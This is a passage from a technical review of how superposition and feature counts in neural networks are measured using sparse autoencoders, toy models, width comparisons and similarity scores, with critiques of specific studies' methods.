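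In a milder version, Korznikov and colleagues let the decoder directions move, but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given unrelated direction is that close to any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10^−315, so these latents almost certainly don't point along individual features of the network. Yet the SAE explained 79% of the variance, and its latents scored 0.88 for how well a language model could describe them, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

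Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual metrics don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. But their claim that the random versions match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. In their own statistical tests, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better causal editing in 20. Training therefore improves the dictionaries, but the live count barely reflects this.

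F could respond differently because it also depends on how evenly the latents are active, but Korznikov and colleagues didn't calculate it. The frozen-encoder version would be the most informative control, since F depends only on the encoder's activations. Computing ψ with both a trained and a frozen encoder, on the same layer and with the same number of latents, would show how much of the value depends on what the SAE has learned.

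## Comparisons at fixed width: layers, training stages and training methods

When two layers have the same width, m cancels, so the ratio of their ψ values equals the ratio of their F values. But the F values must still come from comparable measurements.

### What has to match

The SAEs need the same design, dictionary width and training budget, and the measurements need the same set of inputs. The sparsity penalty should be equally strong relative to the size of the activations. Reconstruction quality should match too, because an SAE that misses half of a layer's variance may also miss many of its features.

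These conditions conflict in practice because one recipe rarely fits every layer equally well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used public SAEs for the 26 layers of a Gemma model, each with about 16,000 latents and as close as possible to 100 active per token. The SAE for layer 0 left 6% of the variance unexplained on the study's own prompts, and the one for layer 22 left 53%.

Explained variance can also be a misleading standard for matching. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a single direction carries 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. If that direction's share is w and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

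unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

Suppose two SAEs each explain 99% of their layer's variance, and the dominant direction's share of that variance, w, is 0.97 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second. The first SAE then misses 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, and the second misses 2%. Since w can differ greatly between layers of the same model, it is better to match SAEs on how much variance they explain outside the dominant direction.

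The number of dead latents can also differ for reasons unrelated to the number of features. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one recipe to the protein model ESM3. It left over 80% of latents dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones. They trace most such differences to the layer's average activation vector. Before training, a latent's input is a constant, which comes from that average, plus a part that varies between inputs. If the constant is negative enough, no input can activate the latent. For random encoder directions, the predicted share of latents that are dead for this reason is

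Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the length of the average vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 inputs. The predicted share is 0.001% at γ = 1, 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15.

A feature count shouldn't depend on the average activation, because the network could shift all its activations by a constant vector and correct for this in the next layer's biases. Subtracting the average activation before training the SAE reduced the initial share of dead latents in ESM3 from 83% to almost zero.

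### The layer profile of Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues measured F in all six layers of Pythia-70M. In each layer they examined the attention output, the feed-forward (MLP) output and the residual stream, all of which have 512 dimensions. They used 20,000 text samples and existing SAEs from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), each with 32,768 latents.

The MLP outputs had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then the attention outputs. F peaked at MLP 1, in the second layer, fell through the middle layers, rose again and dropped at the end. Bereska and colleagues think the ranking fits the view that MLPs store knowledge while attention routes information.

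Their paper gives two values for the peak. A figure caption puts it at 10,000 effective features, or "20×" the number of neurons, while the text gives 5,600, from 21,000 live latents. Dividing by 512 gives a ψ of 19.5 or 10.9. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and its convergence test doesn't resolve it, because the count is reported to level off after 20,000 samples, which is the entire sample. Both values are far above 1, but it is uncertain which layer has the peak if different layers' values came from different calculations.

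The SAEs also fit the layers unequally, although they all had the same penalty. *Sparse Feature Circuits* gives these figures:

| Layer | Attention: live latents | Attention: variance explained | MLP: live latents | MLP: variance explained | Residual: live latents | Residual: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 92% | 40% | 97% | 41% | 92% |
| 1 | 17% | 87% | 44% | 85% | 38% | 85% |
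| 2 | 12% | 90% | 31% | 99% | 27% | 96% |
| 3 | 13% | 89% | 25% | 88% | 22% | 96% |
| 4 | 14% | 83% | 29% | 92% | 27% | 88% |
| 5 | 20% | 89% | 35% | 96% | 45% | 90% |

(The paper says that it counted live latents on 512 tokens, which can't be right. With five latents active per token in MLP 0, at most 2,560 could have fired, but 40% of the dictionary is about 13,100.)

The share of live MLP latents also peaks in layer 1, falls until layer 3 and then rises. The profile of F therefore probably reflects both how many latents are in use and how evenly the SAE uses them. But the SAE for MLP 1 explains the least variance of the six MLP SAEs, so its count is the least complete.

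A different test of quality reverses the order of MLP 1 and MLP 2. Replacing the MLP's output with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 95% of the lost prediction performance in MLP 1 but only 88% in MLP 2, even though the SAE explains 99% of the variance in MLP 2. A dominant direction in MLP 2 could produce this mismatch between variance explained and performance recovered.

Differences in activation size probably don't explain the unequal fits. The loss printed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses the length of the error rather than its square, so doubling every activation doubles both the error term and the penalty, and their balance stays the same. Even so, the average number of active latents per token ranged from 5 in MLP 0 to 215 in the attention output of layer 2.

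The low counts for attention may be partly due to poorly trained SAEs. At least 80% of the latents in every attention SAE were inactive in the sample, and Wang and colleagues eliminated nearly all dead attention latents on a larger model by changing how the SAEs were trained. Until someone repeats the Pythia measurement with better-trained SAEs, the gap between attention and MLP outputs is weak evidence about the network.

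The peak at MLP 1 may depend on the SAEs too. The forum post *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning* describes an earlier set of SAEs, with 8,192 latents each, for the MLP outputs of a version of Pythia-70M. In layer 0, 99.8% of latents were live, compared with 88.7% in layer 1 and 58.7% in layer 2. The live count therefore peaks in layer 0, where a wider SAE might have found more because almost every latent was already live. Nobody has reported F for these SAEs.

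### Other measurements by layer

Bereska and colleagues compare their profile with a rise and fall in intrinsic dimension across layers. More recent studies also find this pattern, but with peaks at different depths. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds the peak 10 to 20% of the way through the network, close to Pythia's early peak, while *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds it in the middle-to-deep layers, with the same pattern visible from early in training.

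*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048. These small values probably reflect how many features are active at once. None of these profiles has the second rise that Bereska and colleagues found in Pythia, so intrinsic dimension measurements support at most the first part of their profile.

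GPT-2's residual stream shows a different trend from Pythia's, where the share of live latents is lowest in layer 3. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* reports results for twelve SAEs, in which the share rises from 80% at layer 0 to 100% at layer 6 and stays there. Once every latent is live, the count can't show whether later layers have more features. Explained variance also falls from 99% to about 91% at layer 10, so equal live counts in the later layers don't mean the dictionaries are equally complete.

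### A network that suddenly generalises

Comparing checkpoints of one network keeps the width and architecture fixed. Bereska and colleagues did this for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. Their network had 48 hidden neurons and learned to add two numbers modulo 53 from 40% of the possible pairs. F fell sharply when the network began to generalise.

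They compared F with the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss decreases. A low coefficient means many nearby settings work about equally well, which is a sign of a simpler model in singular learning theory. The coefficient rose and then fell smoothly, without the sharp drop seen in F. Its correlation with F was 0.908.

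This correlation comes from a single run. Successive checkpoints are not independent, and any two quantities that mostly fall during training will correlate, so the reported p-value below 0.001 overstates the evidence. The timing of the transition is also unclear. Bereska and colleagues place it at "epoch 60", but 60 passes through about 1,120 training pairs in batches of 128 would take about 530 of the 25,000 steps. They probably mean the 60th of their 100 checkpoints, which would be around step 15,000.

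They interpret this as the network replacing many memorised features with a compact method for addition. But F can also fall because a few features grow stronger. If 100 latents have equal shares of the activation and ten of them then grow until they account for 60% of it, F drops from 100 to 47. A few strong features for addition could have this effect while the memorised ones remained. Smaller activations could also lower F if the SAE's penalty stayed fixed and suppressed more of the weak latents. Reporting the number of live latents and the activation size at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

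### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the parity task described earlier, at dropout rates from 0 to 90%. Higher rates steadily reduced F, by up to 50%.

They suggest that dropout forces the network to encode each feature redundantly across several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. A feature spread over two neurons still needs only one dimension, but dropout can make it interfere with another feature spread over the same neurons. In the earlier example with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the features don't interfere while both neurons are on. With the second neuron off, only 0.71(x₁ − x₂) remains, and the two features interfere. The network can avoid this by using only the first direction, but then it represents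 one feature instead of two.

If the redundancy explanation is right, dropout can make neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition. The explanation also fits the finding that wider networks lost a smaller share of their effective features. However, accuracy fell along with F, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had learned less of the task. A change in evenness could also explain a drop of this size, since F falls by 53% in the example with 100 latents even though no features are lost. Comparing networks with equal accuracy and counting their live latents would test the redundancy explanation better.

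### Adversarial training

Adversarial training includes inputs with small changes chosen to increase the network's error. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to such changes, as Elhage and colleagues conjectured, this training should reduce superposition.

Adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* identifies which features such a model drops. In one experiment, 30 of the 100 features had values 30 times as large as the other 70, so small changes to the input could easily swamp the weaker ones. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested. At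 the two highest levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features, or five per dimension, compared with 1.5 after adversarial training. The count is based on the lengths of the feature vectors, not on how evenly the model uses the features, so the drop reflects a change in the number of features.

Bereska and colleagues obtained mixed results with F in image classifiers. Using SAEs with four latents per neuron or channel, they compared F after adversarial training with F after ordinary training at the same width:

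| Networks | Change in F after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two-class tasks | Rises, up to double |
| Ten-class tasks | Falls by up to 60%, especially in early layers |
| One hidden layer with 8 neurons or filters | Falls |
| One hidden layer with 512 neurons or 64 filters | Rises, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Falls by up to 50% |
| ResNet-18, deep layers | Rises up to fourfold |

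They conclude that networks with spare capacity add features that serve as defenses, while networks with little capacity drop features. In some exceptions, F rose under mild adversarial training and fell below its starting value under stronger training.

The increases in F don't necessarily mean that the networks gained features. A network that separates two classes might put most of its activation into a few strong latents. If adversarial training weakened those latents, F would rise even if the set of features stayed the same. But F can't exceed the number of live latents, A, so more even use could quadruple F by itself only if F/A was at most ¼ to begin with. A ratio that low is plausible, since F/A for MLP 1 in Pythia is 0.27 if F is 5,600, or 0.48 if F is 10,000. Decreases in F have no comparable limit, so less even use could also explain the entire 60% fall.

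The fourfold increase in ResNet-18 must have started from a level at which the measure showed no superposition. The dictionary has four latents per channel, so ψ can't exceed 4, and a layer where F quadrupled must have started with a ψ of at most 1.

Differences in the inputs also complicate the comparison. Bereska and colleagues measured F on ordinary images and on images altered as strongly as those used to train each network, and they pooled both sets of measurements when fitting trends. Only the measurements on ordinary images compare the networks on the same inputs.

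Gorton and Lewis reached a different conclusion about ResNet-18. They trained SAEs on ordinary and adversarially trained versions and found that, with the same number of active latents, the SAEs reconstructed activations better for the adversarially trained versions. They take this as evidence of less superposition and say they know of no other change that could explain it. The two studies used different images and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

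Reconstruction could also improve if variance is spread less evenly across directions. Suppose a layer has 100 independent, normally distributed features with orthogonal directions, so there is no superposition. If all the features have the same variance, keeping the ten strongest on each input explains about 44% of the total variance. If ten of the features carry 90% of the variance, keeping those ten explains 90%. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations before training their SAEs, but equalising the variance of individual neurons doesn't equalise it in every direction. Comparing the activation spectra of the two kinds of network would show whether uneven variance accounts for the better reconstruction.

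## Comparisons between widths and architectures

When two layers differ in width, m no longer cancels when comparing their values of ψ = F/m. Most other measures also change with m, even if the layers use superposition to the same extent.

Overlap between features is the simplest case. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/m, so widening a layer from 512 to 2,048 dimensions lowers this average from 0.0020 to 0.0005 even if the features are arranged no better. Multiplying the average by m removes the effect of width.

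Counts of SAE latents are harder to correct, because they depend on how the researcher chooses the dictionary width for each model. Bereska and colleagues usually used four latents per neuron, so the dictionary grows with the layer's width. The alternative is to use the same number of latents for every model.

### A dictionary choice that reverses the ranking

Suppose a narrow layer represents 1,000 features in 100 dimensions and a wide one represents 8,000 features in 400 dimensions. All the features are equally active, and an ideal SAE gives each feature one latent until it runs out of latents. F then equals the number of live latents, and ψ is:

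| Dictionary width | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 latents for both | 10 | 5 |
| 4 latents per dimension | 4 | 4 |
| 16 latents per dimension | 10 | 16 |
| 10,000 latents for both | 10 | 20 |

Only the last row gives the true ratios. With 2,000 latents for each layer, the narrow layer appears to have twice as much superposition as the wide one. With 16 latents per dimension, the wide layer appears to have more. With four per dimension, the two layers appear equal because both dictionaries are full.

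Real SAEs don't reach such a clean limit. The number of live latents for Claude grew roughly as D^0.7, where D is the dictionary size. Suppose two layers follow the same curve because they represent the same features, but one layer is four times as wide. Its true number of features per dimension is then 25% of the other's. Dictionaries of equal size would give the correct 25%, but dictionaries proportional to layer width would give 4^0.7/4, or 66%.

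### Setting the degree of superposition in toy models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* varies superposition and width separately in toy models with 1,000 features, 10 to 100 dimensions and an average of one active feature per input. It controls superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks every feature vector slightly at each training step. With strong weight decay, only about as many features as there are dimensions keep vectors of appreciable length. Negative weight decay pulls the length of every vector towards 1, and nearly all the features remain represented.

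The paper measures superposition by the fraction of features whose vectors are longer than ½. For m = 100, this fraction is about 0.1 with strong weight decay, or one feature per dimension, and 1 with negative weight decay, or ten features per dimension. For m = 10, negative weight decay gives 100 features per dimension. The ratio falls as the model widens only because the experiment uses 1,000 features at every width.

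A vector longer than ½ doesn't guarantee that the model can distinguish its feature from others. In some models, the vectors for the rarer features had an average squared overlap close to 1, so they pointed in nearly the same or opposite directions, but the fraction still counts all of these features as represented. The negative setting also acts directly on the lengths, so a high fraction partly results from the setting itself.

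When the models represented nearly all features, their loss fell roughly as 1/m, unless some features were much more frequent than others. The paper proposes that the same mechanism explains why wider language models predict text better.

### Token vectors in language models

To test this, the paper examines four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The last step in these models multiplies the final activation vector by an output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The paper treats each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. The squared cosine between two rows, averaged over all pairs, was roughly 1/m.

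The data were noisy, and the paper doesn't fit a curve to them. The exponent it reports, 0.91 ± 0.04, describes how fast the part of the loss that depends on model size falls with width.

The paper concludes that language models are in strong superposition, because they have far more tokens than dimensions and every token's row has a nonzero length. But an untrained model with random rows would also meet both conditions.

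Treating tokens as features, which the paper calls a "naive mapping", also assumes that each token is a separate property. The rows for "dog" and "dogs" may combine a smaller set of shared features. A model can also represent many properties that have no token, and the paper suggests that the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number of features. With n set to the vocabulary size, the ratio n/m falls as the width m grows, regardless of what the wider model has learned. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is 98 at a width of 512 and 24 at 2,048.

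The model's predictions also don't fully determine the output rows. Adding the same vector c to every row adds c·h to every token's score and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. If the rows and c have length one and are nearly orthogonal, this raises the cosines between rows from about 0 to about ½, so the average squared cosine becomes about ¼ at any width. In models that reuse the output matrix to represent input tokens, other parts of the model would have to compensate for this change. Subtracting the average row before measuring would remove the ambiguity.

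Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared cosine similarity of about 1/m, so finding this average in a trained network doesn't show whether the network has learned to pack its features. For 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible average is only 1.5% below the random one.

The average squared cosine is a spectral count. For rows of length one, and counting each row with itself, it equals 1 divided by the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ. The 1/m result shows that wider models spread their token vectors over proportionally more dimensions. This was not guaranteed, but it isn't evidence of superposition, because a spectral count can't detect superposition.

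The spread of the overlaps is more informative. The ratio of the squared average absolute cosine to the average squared cosine is 1 if all pairs overlap equally, and 2/π, or about 64%, for random directions in many dimensions. Clusters of similar tokens could lower it further. In the toy models, overlaps between frequent features varied less than those between random directions when feature frequencies were fairly even. The paper computed the mean and variance of the absolute cosines for every language model, which are enough to calculate this ratio, but it compares only the average squared cosine with 1/m.

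### Features per dimension can peak at an intermediate width

Guo and colleagues trained toy models without fixing how many features the models would represent. They used 10,000 equally frequent and equally important features, with about 50 active on each input, and no weight decay. They counted the represented features with r, the effective number computed from the squared lengths of the feature vectors.

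In narrow models, some features had vectors of appreciable length and the rest had vectors with almost no length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. In wider models, more features had vectors of appreciable length. The narrowest model that Guo and colleagues classify as representing every feature had 350 dimensions.

The ratio r/m was above 1 at every width and peaked around this transition. At m = 350, it was about 10,000/350 = 29. At larger widths, r can't grow any further, so the ratio fell to 10 at m = 1,000 and 2 at m = 5,000.

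The transition comes from a trade-off. Leaving a feature out causes an error that doesn't depend on the width. Including it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer widens. If E features are active on average, the two costs balance at a width of order

E log(n/E)

Here that is 50 × ln 200, or about 265, times an unknown constant. Uneven frequencies raise the critical width because, as width grows, the network represents the rarest features last.

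The formula also suggests why the earlier toy models kept nearly all features unless weight decay removed them. With one active feature out of 1,000, the critical width is about ln 1,000 ≈ 7, which is narrower than any model tested. This estimate is rough, especially since many of the models had uneven frequencies, but it suggests that the models were mostly on the falling side of the peak.

A lower ratio in a wider model therefore doesn't mean that the model represents fewer features. Where the ratio falls with width, both models represent every feature, and the wider one has more dimensions to do it in. Where the ratio rises with width, it does so because the wider model leaves out fewer features. Nobody knows which case applies to a given language model, since that depends on n and E.

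Guo and colleagues also trained a version in which all feature vectors had the same length, and its average squared overlap reached the theoretical minimum, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). At m = 5,000, this minimum is half the value for random vectors, so the average can distinguish learned packing from random packing when m is a sizeable fraction of n.

### Graph networks

Pertl and colleagues also found a peak as width grew, but with different measures and probably for a different reason. Their networks processed chains of 20 nodes, each with one of 16 types or none, and had to detect when two neighbours had the same type, which gave 16 classes. They varied the width of the last hidden layer and trained 16 networks at each setting.

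As width increased, both the superposition index (features per effective dimension) and the normalised overlap (0 for the best packing, 1 for a random one) fell, rose near a width of 16, and then fell again. Pertl and colleagues think extra width helps a network both spread out its existing features and form new ones. The second effect dominates near a width of 16. They count only features the network reliably distinguishes, so the set of features changes with width, and part of the rise comes from counting more features.

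In wide networks, the class directions for whole graphs were close to the best packing, while the directions for properties of single nodes often overlapped at least as much as random ones. Pertl and colleagues conclude that the final readout separates features that earlier layers leave mixed. But they removed a shared direction from the graph-level vectors before computing the overlap and left it in the node-level ones, which can change the result a great deal. If 16 orthogonal unit vectors all gain the same unit component orthogonal to them all, their cosines rise from 0 to ½. Subtracting the average vector then brings the cosines to −1/15. Applying the same processing to both levels would show how much of the difference remains.

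A second experiment compares architectures at a fixed width of 16. The networks had to recognise combinations of cycles of three, four, five and six nodes. Pertl and colleagues trained each of three common designs 250 times and recorded how often at least one pair of cycle directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9. They also compared two ways of pooling node vectors into one graph vector, averaging them or taking the largest value in each dimension:

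| Design | Nodes, average | Nodes, largest | Graphs, average | Graphs, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

All the networks have the same width and the same four features, so these figures can be compared directly within each level. Taking the largest value reduced overlap between node directions in every design. In GAT and GIN, that reduction was slight, and overlap between graph directions increased. The figures describe how the networks arranged four known features in 16 dimensions, not how many features they represented.

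### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only k of them. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a version of the toy model in which every expert has its own matrix Wₑ. They compared a dense model with three mixture-of-experts models, all with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The three had 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, and 20 experts with 1, and used k = 1, 2 and 5 respectively.

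Their measure of features per dimension extends the Frobenius count:

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖²_F / m

where m is the width of one expert. The dense model had the highest value, and the value fell as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that more experts mean less superposition.

This trend is hard to interpret because Chaudhari and colleagues describe pₑ both as the probability that the router uses expert e and as the expert's average weight in the output. Dividing by k gives a proper average for the probabilities, which sum to k, but makes the result k times too small for the weights, which sum to 1. If every expert stored two features per dimension, using weights would give 2, 1 and 0.4 for the models with 4, 10 and 20 experts. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model avoids this problem because k is 1 there.

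Part of the trend could also be due to geometry. An expert with one dimension can hold at most two features that a ReLU readout can separate, one in each direction, while a layer with 20 dimensions can hold more than two per dimension.

The formula also doesn't measure how many different features the whole model represents. Four experts that each store the same five features get the same value as four experts that store 20 different features between them. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions in total, Chaudhari and colleagues counted ten represented features in the dense model and eight in a model with three experts.

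Routing limits interference because features in different experts don't overlap when only one expert is active. The dense models still reconstructed their inputs better at every sparsity, with losses 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though the gap narrowed with more experts. However, the dense models used all 20 dimensions on every input, while the mixture-of-experts models used four or five, so a comparison at equal active width could give a different result.

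### More neurons with the same number of parameters

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) widens networks without adding nonzero weights. It splits each neuron into two or four, divides the original neuron's input connections among the new ones so that no two share an input, and removes the smallest weights to compensate for the extra output connections. Training then continues.

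In one task, the network had to detect whether any of eight groups of four inputs was entirely on. A network with eight neurons was 78.7% accurate. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 88.7% when Kong and colleagues divided the inputs at random, and to 99.4% when they kept each group together. In further tests, gains were generally largest in networks with few neurons. Splitting neurons also improved image classifiers.

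Kong and colleagues support their explanation, reduced interference, with two measures. After splitting, the summed feature capacity rose and the average cosine between neurons' weight vectors fell. Both measures tend to change in these directions for reasons unrelated to what the network learns.

Doubling the neurons doubles the upper limit on the summed capacity, so the average over the represented features would be a better guide.

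Splitting the neurons immediately lowers their cosines. Suppose two neurons each divide their inputs randomly in half. A half of one neuron shares about a quarter of all inputs with a half of the other, so their dot product is about a quarter of the original. The product of their lengths is about half the original, so their cosine is also about half. Two halves of the same neuron share no inputs and have a cosine of 0. The fair baseline after splitting in two is therefore slightly below half the original average.

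Features can also overlap even when the cosines between neurons are low. If five features are arranged as a pentagon in two neurons, the two rows of W are orthogonal, but every pair of feature directions overlaps.

The accuracy results are stronger evidence because they show that the gain doesn't come from the number of neurons alone. Networks with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights were generally less accurate if the split neurons could share inputs. This fits the interference explanation but doesn't measure the degree of superposition.

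### Similarity scores between networks

Superposition also complicates comparisons of what two networks represent. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlates these values between two networks. Linear centred kernel alignment is a closely related score. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that for many inputs and uncorrelated features of equal variance, both scores approach

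Tr(G₁G₂) / √(Tr(G₁²) Tr(G₂²))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two networks' tables of overlaps, WᵀW. If both networks hold the same n features in independent random directions, the score is about m/(m + n). For 1,000 features it is 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.33 at a width of 500, although the networks represent exactly the same features in both cases.

Networks with less in common can therefore score higher. If each network has 1,000 features but they share only half, the same calculation gives half the score, which is 0.17 at a width of 500. That is higher than the 0.09 for two networks of width 100 that share all their features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. They suggest that reduced superposition may explain why larger models tend to look more alike.

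If two networks are known to hold the same features in unrelated directions, with equal variances, the formula can be inverted to estimate n as m(1/s − 1), where s is the score. For s = 0.09 and m = 100, this gives about 1,000. Real networks are unlikely to meet these conditions.

SAEs can undo much of the effect. On synthetic data, Liu and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each network's activations, with as many latents as features. Comparing latents instead of activations gave much higher scores when features were sparse enough to recover.

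They also tested pairs of image models, DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs jointly, with a loss that trained each model's latents to reconstruct the other model's activations. The latents also outnumbered the activations two to one. Both choices could improve prediction without any superposition, so this result is weaker evidence than the synthetic one.

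### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons are most reliable when the width and the list of features stay fixed, as in the experiment on pooling. When the width changes, each measure needs its own correction:

| Measure | Effect of width alone | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared overlap | Random value falls as 1/m | The random and minimum values for the same n and m |
| Summed feature dimensionality | Upper limit is m | The average over represented features |
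| Features per dimension, n/m | Falls if n stays the same | n and m separately |
| Live latents or F per dimension | Upper limit is D/m | Results for several dictionary widths |
| Similarity of activations | Rises with m for the same features | Scores for activations and for latents |

For trained networks with unknown features, researchers should compare dictionaries at equal D and again at equal D/m. If the same model ranks higher both times, at similar reconstruction quality, the ranking doesn't depend on how they chose the dictionary width. If the ranking reverses, as in the example with 1,000 and 8,000 features, they need wider dictionaries to draw a conclusion. Measuring random-weight versions of both models in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from architecture alone.

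Another sound option is to probe both models for the same labelled features. If the accuracy threshold is the same and the probes are tested on new inputs, this can show which model makes more of those features readable, but not which has more features overall.

A report should give enough detail for readers to check a comparison and recompute it under another convention. It should include the raw counts as well as the ratios, along with the width, the dictionary width, the sparsity penalty, the number of inputs, the share of latents that are live and the variance explained. For mixtures of experts, it should also include the total width, the width active on one input and the number of distinct features across all experts.
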